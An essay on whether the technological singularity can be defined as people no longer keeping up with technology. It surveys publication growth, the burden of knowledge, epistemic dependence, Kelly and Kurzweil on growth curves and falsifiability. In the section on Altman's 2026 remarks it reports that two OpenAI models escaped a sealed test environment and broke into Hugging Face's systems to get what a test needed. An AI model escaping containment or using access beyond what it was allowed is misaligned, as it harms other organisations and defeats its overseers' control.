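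Counts of publications are better evidence. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four large databases and estimated that the scientific literature has grown by 4.10 percent a year overall since modern science began, doubling every 17.3 years. A model with five periods of different growth rates fitted the data best, and the breaks between periods correspond to events such as industrialization and the Second World War.

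At the overall rate, the literature grows about fivefold during a 40-year career, so a scientist who retires has lived through the publication of some 80 percent of everything in print. Suppose that someone could read every new paper in 1700, and that readers never got any faster. Their successors could read half the new papers after 17 years, and about one in 166,000 by the year 2000. If growth is steady, a scientist retiring in 1850 and one retiring in 2000 would each have seen the same fivefold increase, so no year stands out as the one when science became too large to follow. (Kevin Kelly has used this property of exponential curves as an argument against the singularity itself.)

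The number of papers only roughly measures how much there is to understand, because many papers repeat or correct one another. But it does show that nobody has been able to read all of science for a very long time. Even within the single field of pure mathematics, von Neumann, who died in 1957, estimated that nobody could know more than a third.

### The climb to the frontier

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, tried to measure how this growth affects the people who produce new technology. He starts from Newton's remark about seeing further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and argues that the climb to those shoulders gets longer as knowledge accumulates. Jones calls this the "burden of knowledge". Inventors can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less time for inventing, or by specializing more narrowly,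 which forces them to work with others.

Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

To find out whether such cases were becoming more common, Jones used the 2.1 million patents that the United States granted from 1975 to 1999. He traced individual inventors through them by name and looked up birth dates on a public website.

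| What Jones wanted to know | What he measured | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on teams | Inventors named on each patent | From 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period |
| Length of training | Age at first patent, for people who first appear between 25 and 35 | Up 0.66 years per decade |
| Specialization | How often an inventor working alone changes field between one patent and the next | Down about 6 percent per decade |

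Team size rose in all 36 areas of technology that Jones examined, while age at first patent rose in 29 of them and specialization in 34. He also compared the areas with one another. To his surprise, inventors start at about age 29 in almost every area, whether they work on furniture or on nuclear technology, but average team size ranges from 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones also measured how much earlier work lay behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents that built on more earlier work had larger teams and more specialized inventors, but those inventors had started at nearly the same age as others.

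His explanation is that people choose their fields partly by what they can earn. If one field required ten more years of study for the same income, few would enter it. Deep fields therefore attract people by letting each of them learn a narrower part. This suggests that people in different fields learn similar amounts before starting work, and that deeper fields divide their knowledge among more people.

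The age result is the weakest of the three. Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they were not a random sample. His age limits also exclude late starters, and Brandeis University's *The Age of Invention* reports that 22 percent of first-time patent filers in another study were over 50. The changes are also slow. The average age at first patent rises by 0.66 years per decade, or about one year every 15 years.

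The shift to teams began long before Jones's data. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) examined more than 1.6 million American patents from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and found that teams of engineers began rapidly replacing individual craftsmen in the early 1920s. The change spread through industrial research laboratories, about two decades before the first electronic computers. A craftsman who made a complete device could understand all of it, but an engineer in a laboratory often didn't need to.

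Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, studied 47,959 scientific articles from six fields. The average team kept growing, by about 37 percent between 2010 and 2022, and papers covered a narrower range of topics. But the range of topics that an established researcher had recently worked on hardly changed. So larger teams don't necessarily mean that each member knows less, and the narrowing that Jones found among inventors may not be universal. Nee and colleagues found no systematic break in these trends between 2022, when generative AI became widely available, and 2025.

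Some critics doubt that the burden of knowledge must keep growing. *Against the burden of knowledge*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, points out that new theories can make old learning unnecessary. Medieval astronomers spent their lives mastering Ptolemy's loops within loops, which their successors eventually no longer needed after Copernicus put the sun at the center. The example simplifies the history a little, since Copernicus kept some loops of his own, and one reader replied that physics students still begin with Newton a century after Einstein. The researcher Christopher Esposito, quoted in the UCLA Anderson Review, argues that because ideas do go out of date, economists may overstate how much a new inventor has to learn.

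The essay has a better argument about tools. A software entrepreneur doesn't need to study chip design or network theory, because she can buy a laptop. This is a good reply to Jones's worry that the burden slows economic growth, but it doesn't show that people still understand their technology, because the entrepreneur can work without understanding the laptop.

### Somebody understood each part

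The claim that people lost track of technology long ago is true of individuals. Nobody in 1950 understood all of the technology then in use, and probably nobody did in 1850 either. The best reply is that keep-up definitions are about what people understand collectively. No one person understands a 747, but one group of engineers understands its engines, another understands its wings, and each group relies on the other.

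In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Because he struggled with freshman calculus, he thinks he might never be able to follow the evidence for relativity, however long he tried. He argues that such beliefs are still rational if he has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for them. A person who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder beliefs, because there isn't time to check more than a little of it well.

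Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper on charmed particles, which exist for only a tiny fraction of a second. It had 99 authors. The equipment took about 50 person-years to build and improve, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The authors divided into five groups to analyze more than two million pictures, in which they found 47 of the events they wanted. One group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the analysis. A physicist working alone would have died before finishing. One of the authors, William Bugg, expected another team to have a better method within three years, so that physicist's result would also have been obsolete.

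Many of the paper's 99 authors could not have said how a particular number in it was calculated. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig sees two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, perhaps without even fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no single member does. *Group agency and epistemic dependency* argues that he need not choose, because a group can know something and its members can then rely on the group. In *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, Miller and Freiman call trust the "glue" that turns such divided work into knowledge.

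On either description, Hardwig argues, A can trust B because B trusts C, but the chain of trust "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". If a hundred people believe something only because the others do, they have no knowledge of it. The division of labor has worked because, for each part, the chain ended with a person who had done the work.

Hanson's claim that humanity has no limit on the complexity it can handle relies on this kind of division. He saw no reason to expect individual limits to halt progress. The history of the last century supports him so far, but "no limit" is too strong. People also have to understand how the parts affect one another. Ninety-nine authors form 4,851 pairs, and 990 would form nearly half a million. Organizations manage this by splitting into groups and agreeing on what each will deliver to the others, so most pairs never need to talk.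 That works only if the problem can be divided. If a single idea took longer than a working life to learn, or had too many pieces for one mind to hold at once, narrower specialization would not help.

The reply also covers only some senses of keeping up. It works for understanding and contributing, since groups do both, but it does little for prediction. Chislenko complained that nobody had a model of where civilization was heading, and adding more specialists in engines and wings doesn't produce one.

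### A part that nobody understands

The division of labor would fail in a new way if no person or group understood some important part of technology. Often only a few people have been able to explain a given part, and for one step in making the microprocessor, apparently only one person could. Losing the last expert is a bigger change than going from a thousand experts to one, because a single expert can still teach others.

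People have long used things that nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of the twentieth century before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. But chemists knew how to make it and doctors could test whether it worked, and once researchers found the explanation, other people could learn it. It would be new for a machine to have an explanation that no human could learn, even with the machine as a patient teacher.

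A part that nobody has understood may also be one that somebody could understand. A company might release AI-written software that no employee has read, because the company was careless or busy. Nobody understands that software, but any competent programmer could after a week with the code. Only a part that nobody can understand would show that people had reached a limit.

If such a limit existed, Hardwig's chain would end with a machine. One could count the machine as a member of the community and say that the community still knows. But this raises the same dilemma as enhanced people, because "we" would then include the thing that "we" could not follow.

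The practical difference is whether another person can check the expert. Hardwig observes that a layman can't judge an expert's reasons and must ask other questions instead, such as whether the expert is biased, lying or covering for a colleague. Experts worry less about this with one another because they can test each other's arguments and will catch a colleague who is biased or dishonest. A patient who doubts her cardiologist can ask another. If no human understood the part, everyone would be in the patient's position and could get a second opinion only from another machine.

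People could still check some results without understanding how they were produced. Passengers can see that a plane flies, and software can confirm that a proof is correct even if no mathematician has followed it. But such tests cover only what someone thought to test. An engineer who understands a wing can predict how it will behave in weather it has not been tested in, and can redesign it when the requirements change. Without such engineers, people would have to ask the machine for predictions and redesigns and trust its answers.

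## Could anyone living through it tell that it had happened?

People who lost the ability to follow technology might not notice when it happened. Kevin Kelly argued in his 2006 Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* that a singularity will always seem to be just ahead. He reposted it in 2026 with a note calling the singularity "an ongoing illusion". His argument is based partly on the shape of growth curves and partly on what anyone can see from inside a large change.

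### Why every year looks like the steep part

Suppose some measure of technology doubles every two years. On a chart with a linear scale that ends today, the curve stays near the bottom for most of its length and then climbs almost straight up at the right-hand edge. Two years before the end it is at half its final height, four years before at a quarter, and 20 years before at about a thousandth. These fractions are the same whatever year the chart ends, so the steep part always appears at the end.

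A chart of exponential growth that ends in 2006 shows progress going vertical in 2006. If the chart is extended to 2026, 2006 lies on the flat part and progress goes vertical in 2026. Kelly reproduces drawings by Philip Winston that extend the curve ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that looked vertical flattens and a new vertical part appears at the end. Kelly concludes that the singularity is "simply a phantom" that appears whenever someone looks back along exponential growth. People who say that progress has just become explosive may be describing their charts correctly, but people in any earlier year could have said the same, just as scholars complained for centuries that there were too many books.

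Kelly's most memorable example is weaker. It is based on "Countdown to Singularity", a chart from Kurzweil's 2005 book on which the major steps in biological and technological evolution fall along a nearly straight line. The writer Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, so that it seemed to show the singularity happening now. Kelly added that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening then.

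Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid" because the chart's time axis is logarithmic. Each equal step along the axis divides the number of years before the present by ten, from 1,000 to 100 to 10 and so on, so the line can continue forever without reaching the present, let alone the future. Kurzweil would extend a chart only if its time axis were linear, and only after checking that some technology could sustain the growth.

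He is right about this, but the same fact explains why Franklin's chart would have misled him. An event 10,000 years before 2000 is 9,800 years before 1800, and those two distances fall at almost the same spot on a logarithmic scale. Apart from the last few centuries, Franklin's chart would have looked like Kurzweil's, and it would have pointed to 1800 because he would have measured every date back from 1800. So nobody can use this chart to date the singularity. Kelly doesn't need it, since the doubling example works on an ordinary chart.

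### Equal growth, unequal effects

Kurzweil agreed that an exponential curve "looks the same everywhere", but pointed out that its effects grow. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, doubled three times from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network doubled three times again, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and this changed life for much of the world.

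This is a good reply, and it helps keep-up definitions in particular. In the earlier model, output doubled every year while people's capacity stayed fixed. Year four mattered only because output then passed what people could absorb, not because the output curve changed. Kelly's argument shows that the growth curve alone can't determine the date, but a keep-up definition can also use the limit on what people can absorb.

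Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on the billionfold increase in intelligence quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings and a millionfold increase about 20, so at one doubling a year, choosing a millionfold increase would make the date ten years earlier. Nothing about the curve makes a billion a better threshold than a million.

At the end of his reply, Kurzweil wrote, "I agree that the singularity is not a discrete event." A year earlier he had written of a point that "will mark the Singularity". He can hold both views if the point is a convention. Night turns into day gradually, but almanacs can print a time for dawn because astronomers agreed to define it by the sun's angle below the horizon, which anyone can measure. A keep-up definition would need an agreed measure of how well people follow technology, and an agreed value at which they count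 as no longer keeping up.

Alternatively, we could call the singularity a period rather than a point. Then "it has begun" might be true for decades, and people could say so long before anyone had failed to keep up. This change would weaken Vinge's definition less, because he defined the singularity by the creation of a superhuman mind. But if machines pass people in one skill after another, that creation won't have an exact date either.

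### A curve with a date of its own

Some growth curves do single out a date. On a simple hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half the time left before that date. The table compares such a curve, h(t) = 4/(4 − t), with an exponential that doubles every two years.

| Years from the start | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
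| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | no value |

The date when a hyperbolic curve would become infinite is called its pole. People living through the growth can calculate it, because the time left at the end of each doubling equals the length of that doubling. They will get the same date whichever year they do the calculation. On the exponential curve, they will always find that the last doubling took two years, and they can't calculate a date from that.

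But the two curves are almost the same for the first two years, so an observer with rough data might not know which one growth was following. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a pole only means that growth must leave the curve before that point.

The best-known pole in the study of human affairs fell on Friday, 13 November 2026. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to the history of world population. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used 24 estimates for the years 0 to 1958. They reasoned that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population gets better at overcoming natural hazards and then grows faster still. The fitted curve was N = 1.79 × 10^11/τ^0.99, where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until the pole.

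They gave the pole a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years, so the exact day was partly a joke. They also calculated that, with the population data of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. Franklin's chart, by contrast, would have given the year he drew it, whenever that was.

Time's report on the paper, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), explained that von Foerster didn't really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. He wanted governments to control population growth. The date later spread on social media, and the fact-checkers at Faktoje (2024) rated a rumor about it false. But they wrote that the equation had the population growing exponentially and doubling every year, which would never make it infinite.

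The day has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. The middle column of this table gives the formula's result for the middle of each year.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

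World population stayed above the curve for more than thirty years. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes the 1975 article "Is Doomsday on Target?" and the 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the pole. *End of the world in 2026?* plots newer data and puts the break at around 2000.

Yet the trend had ended long before that. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) dates the change to the 1960s, when population growth began to slow, and says that this "cancelled" the singularity. The population stayed above the curve for decades because it had started with a lead. In 1987 the curve required growth of about 2.5 percent a year, but the actual rate was about 1.8 percent. The 1987 article was correct about the total, but a reader who compared the growth rates could have seen that the population would soon fall below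 the curve.

Kelly worries that people can't tell when a singularity has arrived. In this case people had trouble telling that one was no longer coming, although the data were public and the curve was simple. The curve was also less certain than it looked, since *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a similar curve with a pole near 2100 and a slightly different exponent also fits the population record reasonably well. And Alexander thinks AI might restart the old feedback loop, because money could then buy more researchers without the wait for people to be born and grow up.

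*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) tried the same exercise on AI, half as a joke. It fitted hyperbolic curves to five measures and got a date in 2034, with a countdown in milliseconds. The measures were scores on a test called MMLU, the amount of text a dollar buys from a language model, the gaps between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behavior in AI. When all five were fitted together, the best date was always infinitely far away. Only the count of papers, fitted alone, curved toward infinity at a finite date, so the 2034 date depends entirely on that measure.

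Pedersen acknowledges most of the weaknesses. The series on AI-written code has only two data points, so a hyperbola with two adjustable numbers will fit it perfectly. Three of the test scores were wrong at first, but correcting them didn't change the date because the scores had no influence on it.

The post concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people get excited about them faster and faster. But Pedersen had taken the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. Test scores also can't go above 100 percent, so they could never have shown a pole. The exercise did show a surge of papers on one fashionable topic, which could mean that researchers are falling behind or that more of them are paying attention.

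### Looking back from the next level

Kelly considers his other argument more important. He expects a real change of level, in which the rules change, but thinks nobody will perceive it until they have reached the new level. From the level of a single cell, going from a few brain cells to a mind would look like the gradual addition of more cells. He also tells a friend's joke about cavemen around a fire, one of whom exclaims that they are all talking. The others ask what talking is. Kelly argues that this could never have happened, because language came too gradually for anyone to notice. When he described the idea to the technology investor Esther Dyson, she compared it to waking up, since a dreamer doesn't know there is anything to wake from.

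In the comments on Kelly's 2026 repost, a reader objected that a change of level has nothing to do with the rate of growth. Water that cools by one degree a minute freezes at a definite temperature, although the cooling doesn't speed up beforehand. Kelly agreed and said he had confused the two. He now thought "we could have a phase transition any day now". A sudden change could therefore still be coming, but his argument about curves shows that we can't predict when from a curve's steepness.

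People can probably recognize some great changes as they happen. Those who read about the atomic bomb in August 1945 knew within days that something fundamental had changed. Language probably took far longer than one lifetime to develop, so nobody could compare life before and after it. But if AI transformed the world in ten years, most adults would remember how it was before.

Another advantage of keep-up definitions is that people can sometimes check for themselves whether they are keeping up. A beginner watching chess masters knows he is lost, and so does a mathematician who has spent a month on a proof without following it. People can notice that they don't understand something without reaching the level needed to understand it. They are more likely to miss their own confusion if a machine gives them a fluent summary and they mistake following it for understanding the subject, or if they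 stop trying to follow because everything works.

### People who say it has begun

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepts much of what Kelly wrote but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He agreed that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Kelly had taken this as proof of an illusion, but Altman used it to explain why a real singularity, which "happens bit by bit", felt so ordinary from inside.

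His criterion was that AI had begun to help researchers build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but admitted it was not the same as an AI updating its own code without help. Fortune (2025) left out that admission when it described the event horizon as the point "at which AI begins to improve itself".

Neither version concerns whether people can keep up. Altman expected people to adapt to almost anything, and thought living through the change would "feel impressive but manageable". He also said which advances he thought likely in 2026 and 2027, which is odd if humanity has already passed a horizon that is supposed to make the future unpredictable.

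In July 2026 Altman went further and told the podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get what they needed for the test. In the remarks that reporters quoted, Altman gave no criterion for the singularity and said only that this was the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about over lunch.

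Journalists therefore supplied their own criteria. On July 27, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. The same day, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described it as AI that surpasses humans. AI could meet one of these criteria years before the other.

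Altman's critics used still other tests. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity would require AI to escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself. The OpenAI models had been working on a task people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. One critic in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* found no evidence of "a runaway cycle beyond human control". Riemer and Peter (2026) also rejected the claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. The Week quotes their objection that there is "no single ladder" on which machines could overtake people.

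In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) reports that two South African experts agreed on a test for the singularity but still disagreed about whether AI had passed it.

Elon Musk has announced the singularity at least twice. In July he wrote "We are in the Singularity" under a post about recent advances, without giving a criterion. According to *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a news item reposted on a forum, he wrote on November 22 that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". He also welcomed readers to the singularity because a new version of Tesla's driving software was supposedly 25 times safer. Superintelligence is one of the term's usual meanings, but safer driving is not, and Musk has a commercial interest in that claim because his company sells the software.

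Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, makes a more careful claim about a different threshold, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), he suggests that society may already have entered that era without fully recognizing it. One of his reasons is that most people have quietly adapted to AI abilities that seemed unimaginable a few years ago. If so, adapting successfully may keep people from noticing that their understanding has fallen behind.

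On December 6, 2026, Altman told another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Over 18 months, he had gone from saying that humanity was past the event horizon, to saying it was in the singularity, to saying the singularity had yet to start. He may have changed his definition of the singularity more than his opinion of how far AI had come. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he now spoke of full recursive self-improvement as a button that nobody had yet pressed. He also wanted governments to limit how far AI gets ahead of people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

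That is close to a keep-up definition, and the word "still" implies that people have not yet fallen behind. Altman doubted that the limit had to be permanent, because he thought people would get smarter. Sanders adds that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so no one can say which of Altman's three announcements was wrong.

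## Could the claim ever be proved false?

Defining the singularity as the point where people can no longer follow technical progress is a choice about how to use a word, so others can call it confusing or useless but not mistaken. The claim that such a point will come could be false, because it might never come. Yudkowsky writes in his article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that a thesis needs "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition".

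Critics sometimes call claims about the singularity unfalsifiable. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who compared Einstein's physics with the psychoanalysis of Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory and Newton's predicted different shifts in the apparent positions of stars near the sun, so Arthur Eddington's measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have refuted Einstein. Popper thought that no human behavior could refute psychoanalysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells his example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dives in to save it. The psychoanalyst explains the first man by repression and the second by sublimation, and could also have explained their behavior if they had changed places. Popper concluded that a scientific theory must rule something out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's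 *Karl Popper*, he also insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

This standard is less strict than it sounds. When astronomers found that Uranus was off its predicted course, they kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Popper approved, because the proposal told them where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune there. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that if they had found nothing, they would have blamed the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids and kept Newton's laws anyway. Popper also didn't think that unfalsifiable ideas were meaningless, and he allowed that they could become testable later, as Copernicus's did. So if nobody can test the keep-up claim as it stands, that is a problem with its wording and not evidence that it is false.

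### Dates that can pass

"One day people will be unable to follow technical progress" can't be proved false, because if it hasn't happened by a given year, it may happen the year after. "All men are mortal" has the same defect, since however old a man gets, he may still die tomorrow. Popper answered that such a sentence draws support from a riskier one, such as "all men die before the age of 150", which a single man who reached 150 would refute.

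A prediction whose deadline moves each time someone repeats it is almost as hard to disprove as one with no deadline. When Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, he mentioned Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for the last thirty years. To avoid what he called "relative-time ambiguity", he gave a window of 2005 to 2030, which still has four years to run. But that window is for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and people could become unable to keep up earlier or later than that.

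Vinge also predicted that if no singularity was coming, hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s, because designers would be unable to automate the work of designing ever more complex machines. This is the kind of sign Popper asked for, and it did not appear. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. Individual chips may have improved more slowly toward the end, but machines that use many chips at once seem to have made up the difference. This supports Vinge a little. But in the same essay as his prediction, Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, so a believer can keep the claim even if no singularity ever comes, by concluding that it was never possible.

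Kurzweil set a date of 2045, so anyone will be able to check his forecasts of computing power in 2046. It will be harder to check whether unenhanced people can still follow technical progress, because he left that part vague. A forecast of economic growth would have been another check, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds him reluctant to turn his ideas into figures for gross domestic product.

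Some predicted dates have already passed. David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) lists Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a singularity by 2021. Good had called his forecast only "more probable than not", so one miss is little evidence against his judgment, and Yudkowsky had stopped endorsing his long before 2021. A missed date refutes the date, not the whole idea. But if forecasters keep moving the date without explaining what went wrong, or without predicting anything new, they are shielding the idea from refutation, as Popper accused Marxists of doing when the revolutions they predicted didn't happen.

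The historian Michael Bess goes further in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, calling Kurzweil's vision "neither verifiable nor falsifiable". He means Kurzweil's story of a universe heading toward a goal, in which humanity eventually fills all matter with mind. Bess argues that someone would have to stand outside history and see the whole of it to check that story. That seems right, but his argument doesn't apply to Kurzweil's prediction that the singularity will come in 2045.

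Bess attacks another part of Kurzweil's argument by taking its numbers literally. On his reading, a twentieth century's worth of progress would take 20 years at the pace of the year 2000, and the pace would then double after 14 years, again after 7, and so on. By the fifteenth doubling, around 2028 if counted from 2000, the doublings would be eight hours apart. Bess finds this absurd. He may have read Kurzweil too literally, but the claim as he reads it is falsifiable because it sets a date for the eight-hour doublings.

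### One person who can explain it

The claim "No human can follow this result" has the opposite problem. One person can refute it by explaining the result, but it can't be proved true, however many people fail to understand the result.

Even if a search finds nobody who can follow a result, many such people may exist. If *n* people chosen at random all fail at something, we can be 95 percent confident that the share who would succeed is below roughly 3/*n*. So if 300 randomly chosen specialists all fail to follow a result, the share of specialists who could is probably under 1 percent. In a field of 10,000 specialists, nearly a hundred could still understand it. Someone in a field the search didn't cover may also understand it.

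The people who failed may also succeed later. For about 1,400 years, nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs. An investigator who interviewed every scholar in Europe in 1800 could have correctly reported that none of them could read the script. But if the report had said that people were incapable of ever learning to read it, Champollion's decipherment in 1822 would have refuted it.

Someone who denies that people will ever fall behind claims that for every technical development, there is somebody who can follow it. The philosopher John Watkins called sentences of this form "all-and-some", and gave the example "For every metal there is a melting point." Finding that tungsten is still solid at 3,000 degrees Celsius doesn't refute that sentence, because tungsten might melt at a higher temperature (it does, at about 3,400). Nor can anyone prove the sentence by melting metals one at a time, since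 there may always be another metal. In the same way, a result that nobody has explained doesn't show that nobody can, and a thousand explained results don't show that people will explain the next one. The claim that people will fall behind is therefore as hard to refute as its denial is to prove, and as hard to prove as its denial is to refute. *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?* (1986) argues from a case in economics that some sentences of this form can be refuted, but the ones about melting points and about following every development seem to be irrefutable.

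Adding an upper limit can make a claim possible to disprove. "Every metal melts below 4,000 degrees" could be proved false, and so could "somebody can explain every new result within a year", which limits the *comprehension lag*, the time between a result appearing and qualified people understanding it. But a result that exceeds this limit shows only that nobody explained it within a year.

### How much understanding, and whose?

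Suppose an AI system produces a new theorem. One mathematician understands the statement, a second has checked each line of the proof, a third sees why the proof had to work, and a fourth can use the method on a different problem. People could reasonably say that only the last three follow the theorem, only the last two, or only the fourth.

A claim can be meaningful even if its terms have no sharp boundary. "Bald" has none, yet some men are plainly bald. Similarly, if nobody could get past the first page of anything new, people would stop arguing about what "follow" means. The vague boundary matters while people's ability to follow new work is declining, which could last for decades. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge allowed that if the transition took years, its exact beginning and end might be "a matter of debate".

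Scientists face a version of this problem with every observation, because someone can always question the instrument or the person reading it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper answered that testing has to stop at statements researchers agree to accept, much as a trial stops at a verdict. The jury follows rules set before the trial, and a court can later overturn its verdict. A panel of examiners could decide in the same way whether someone has followed a result. But a test can't settle a dispute if the two sides won't accept the same observations, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. People who disagree about the singularity would therefore have to agree on the examiners first.

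They would also have to agree on who counts as human. Suppose that in 2045 engineers can still follow the newest machines, but only with AI assistants to explain them. A defender of Kurzweil could reply that these engineers are enhanced, so his forecast about unenhanced people stands. The reply is fair if the defender predicts that the engineers will fail without their assistants, because that can be tested by taking the assistants away, much as astronomers could look for their unseen planet. If the engineers then succeed and the defender decides that search engines were an enhancement too, the reply resembles the Marxists' excuses. Listing the permitted aids in advance would prevent this.

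### Can people certify what they don't understand?

A mathematician might report that an AI system's proof is beyond human understanding. But if she doesn't understand it, she can't rule out by reading it that it is nonsense, or an easy argument badly written. Anyone who could do so would have understood the proof, and her report would be false. Kelly's view that nobody can perceive the singularity from inside raises a similar doubt.

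Machine-checked proofs remove part of this difficulty. Every step is written in a formal language, and a program confirms that it obeys the rules of logic. The program can be short enough for people to read and trust, however long the proof is. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same color, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. Their proof of the second part took up 200 terabytes. At 3,000 characters a page and a page a minute, reading it nonstop would take about 127,000 years. Programs have checked the proof, so people know it isn't nonsense even though nobody has read it.

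Somebody could still find a short, illuminating proof of the theorem next year. The program certifies the theorem but gives no information about what people are able to learn. It is also unclear whether the existing proof is beyond human understanding. Its makers know exactly how it works because they designed the method, which split the problem into nearly a trillion cases and settled each one. But nobody can yet explain why the number should be 7,825.

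Showing that particular people don't understand something is easier, because an examiner needs only an answer key. Suppose someone puts an error in a different place in each of nine copies of a computer-checked proof, then gives candidates those copies and the intact one. The checking program identifies the intact version, so the examiner doesn't have to understand any of them. Candidates who can't beat one chance in ten have shown that they don't follow the proof. Passing is weaker evidence that they do, since a patient candidate might find the errors line by line without understanding the proof's overall plan. Outside mathematics and software there is usually no such program, but an examiner can often ask candidates to predict what will happen if a device is altered, then alter it and check.

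People who can't follow a development can still show that it works and that certain others failed to follow it in a given time, but they can't show that nobody ever will. The objection therefore defeats a claim about what humans could ever understand, but not one about what named people understood by a certain date.

### A version that could fail

An invented forecast can fill in all the blanks that keep-up definitions usually leave. It states that people will be unable to follow AI research published in 2034, and it comes with these rules:

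| Blank | Choice |
|---|---|
| Which people? | Teams of five, drawn by lot from 200 working researchers whom believers and skeptics jointly name in 2030 |
| Which technology? | 100 results drawn at random from the year's papers at the three largest machine-learning conferences |
| What must they do? | Answer 20 questions on each result about how it would change if someone altered part of the method, with four possible answers to each |
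| How soon? | Within 90 days of receiving the paper |
| With what aids? | Search engines, textbooks and ordinary programming tools, but no language model and no running of the altered method |
| What is the pass mark? | 14 correct answers out of 20, where guessing would give about 5 |

The examiners get their answer key by running the altered methods. If the teams fail on at least 60 of the 100 results, the forecast is right, and if they fail on 40 or fewer, it is wrong. A count in between leads to a second sample, because chance can move a sample of 100 by about ten points in either direction. The test would be expensive, because five people working for 90 days on each of 100 results comes to more than 120 person-years.

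This forecast can be proved false, but it has lost much of what made the original claim interesting. It replaces "no human" with 200 people and "cannot" with "did not in 90 days". It also counts only conference papers as technical progress, which leaves out whatever companies keep secret. The ban on language models puts the researchers in conditions that few of them will be used to by then, but lifting it would let them hand in a model's answers as their own.

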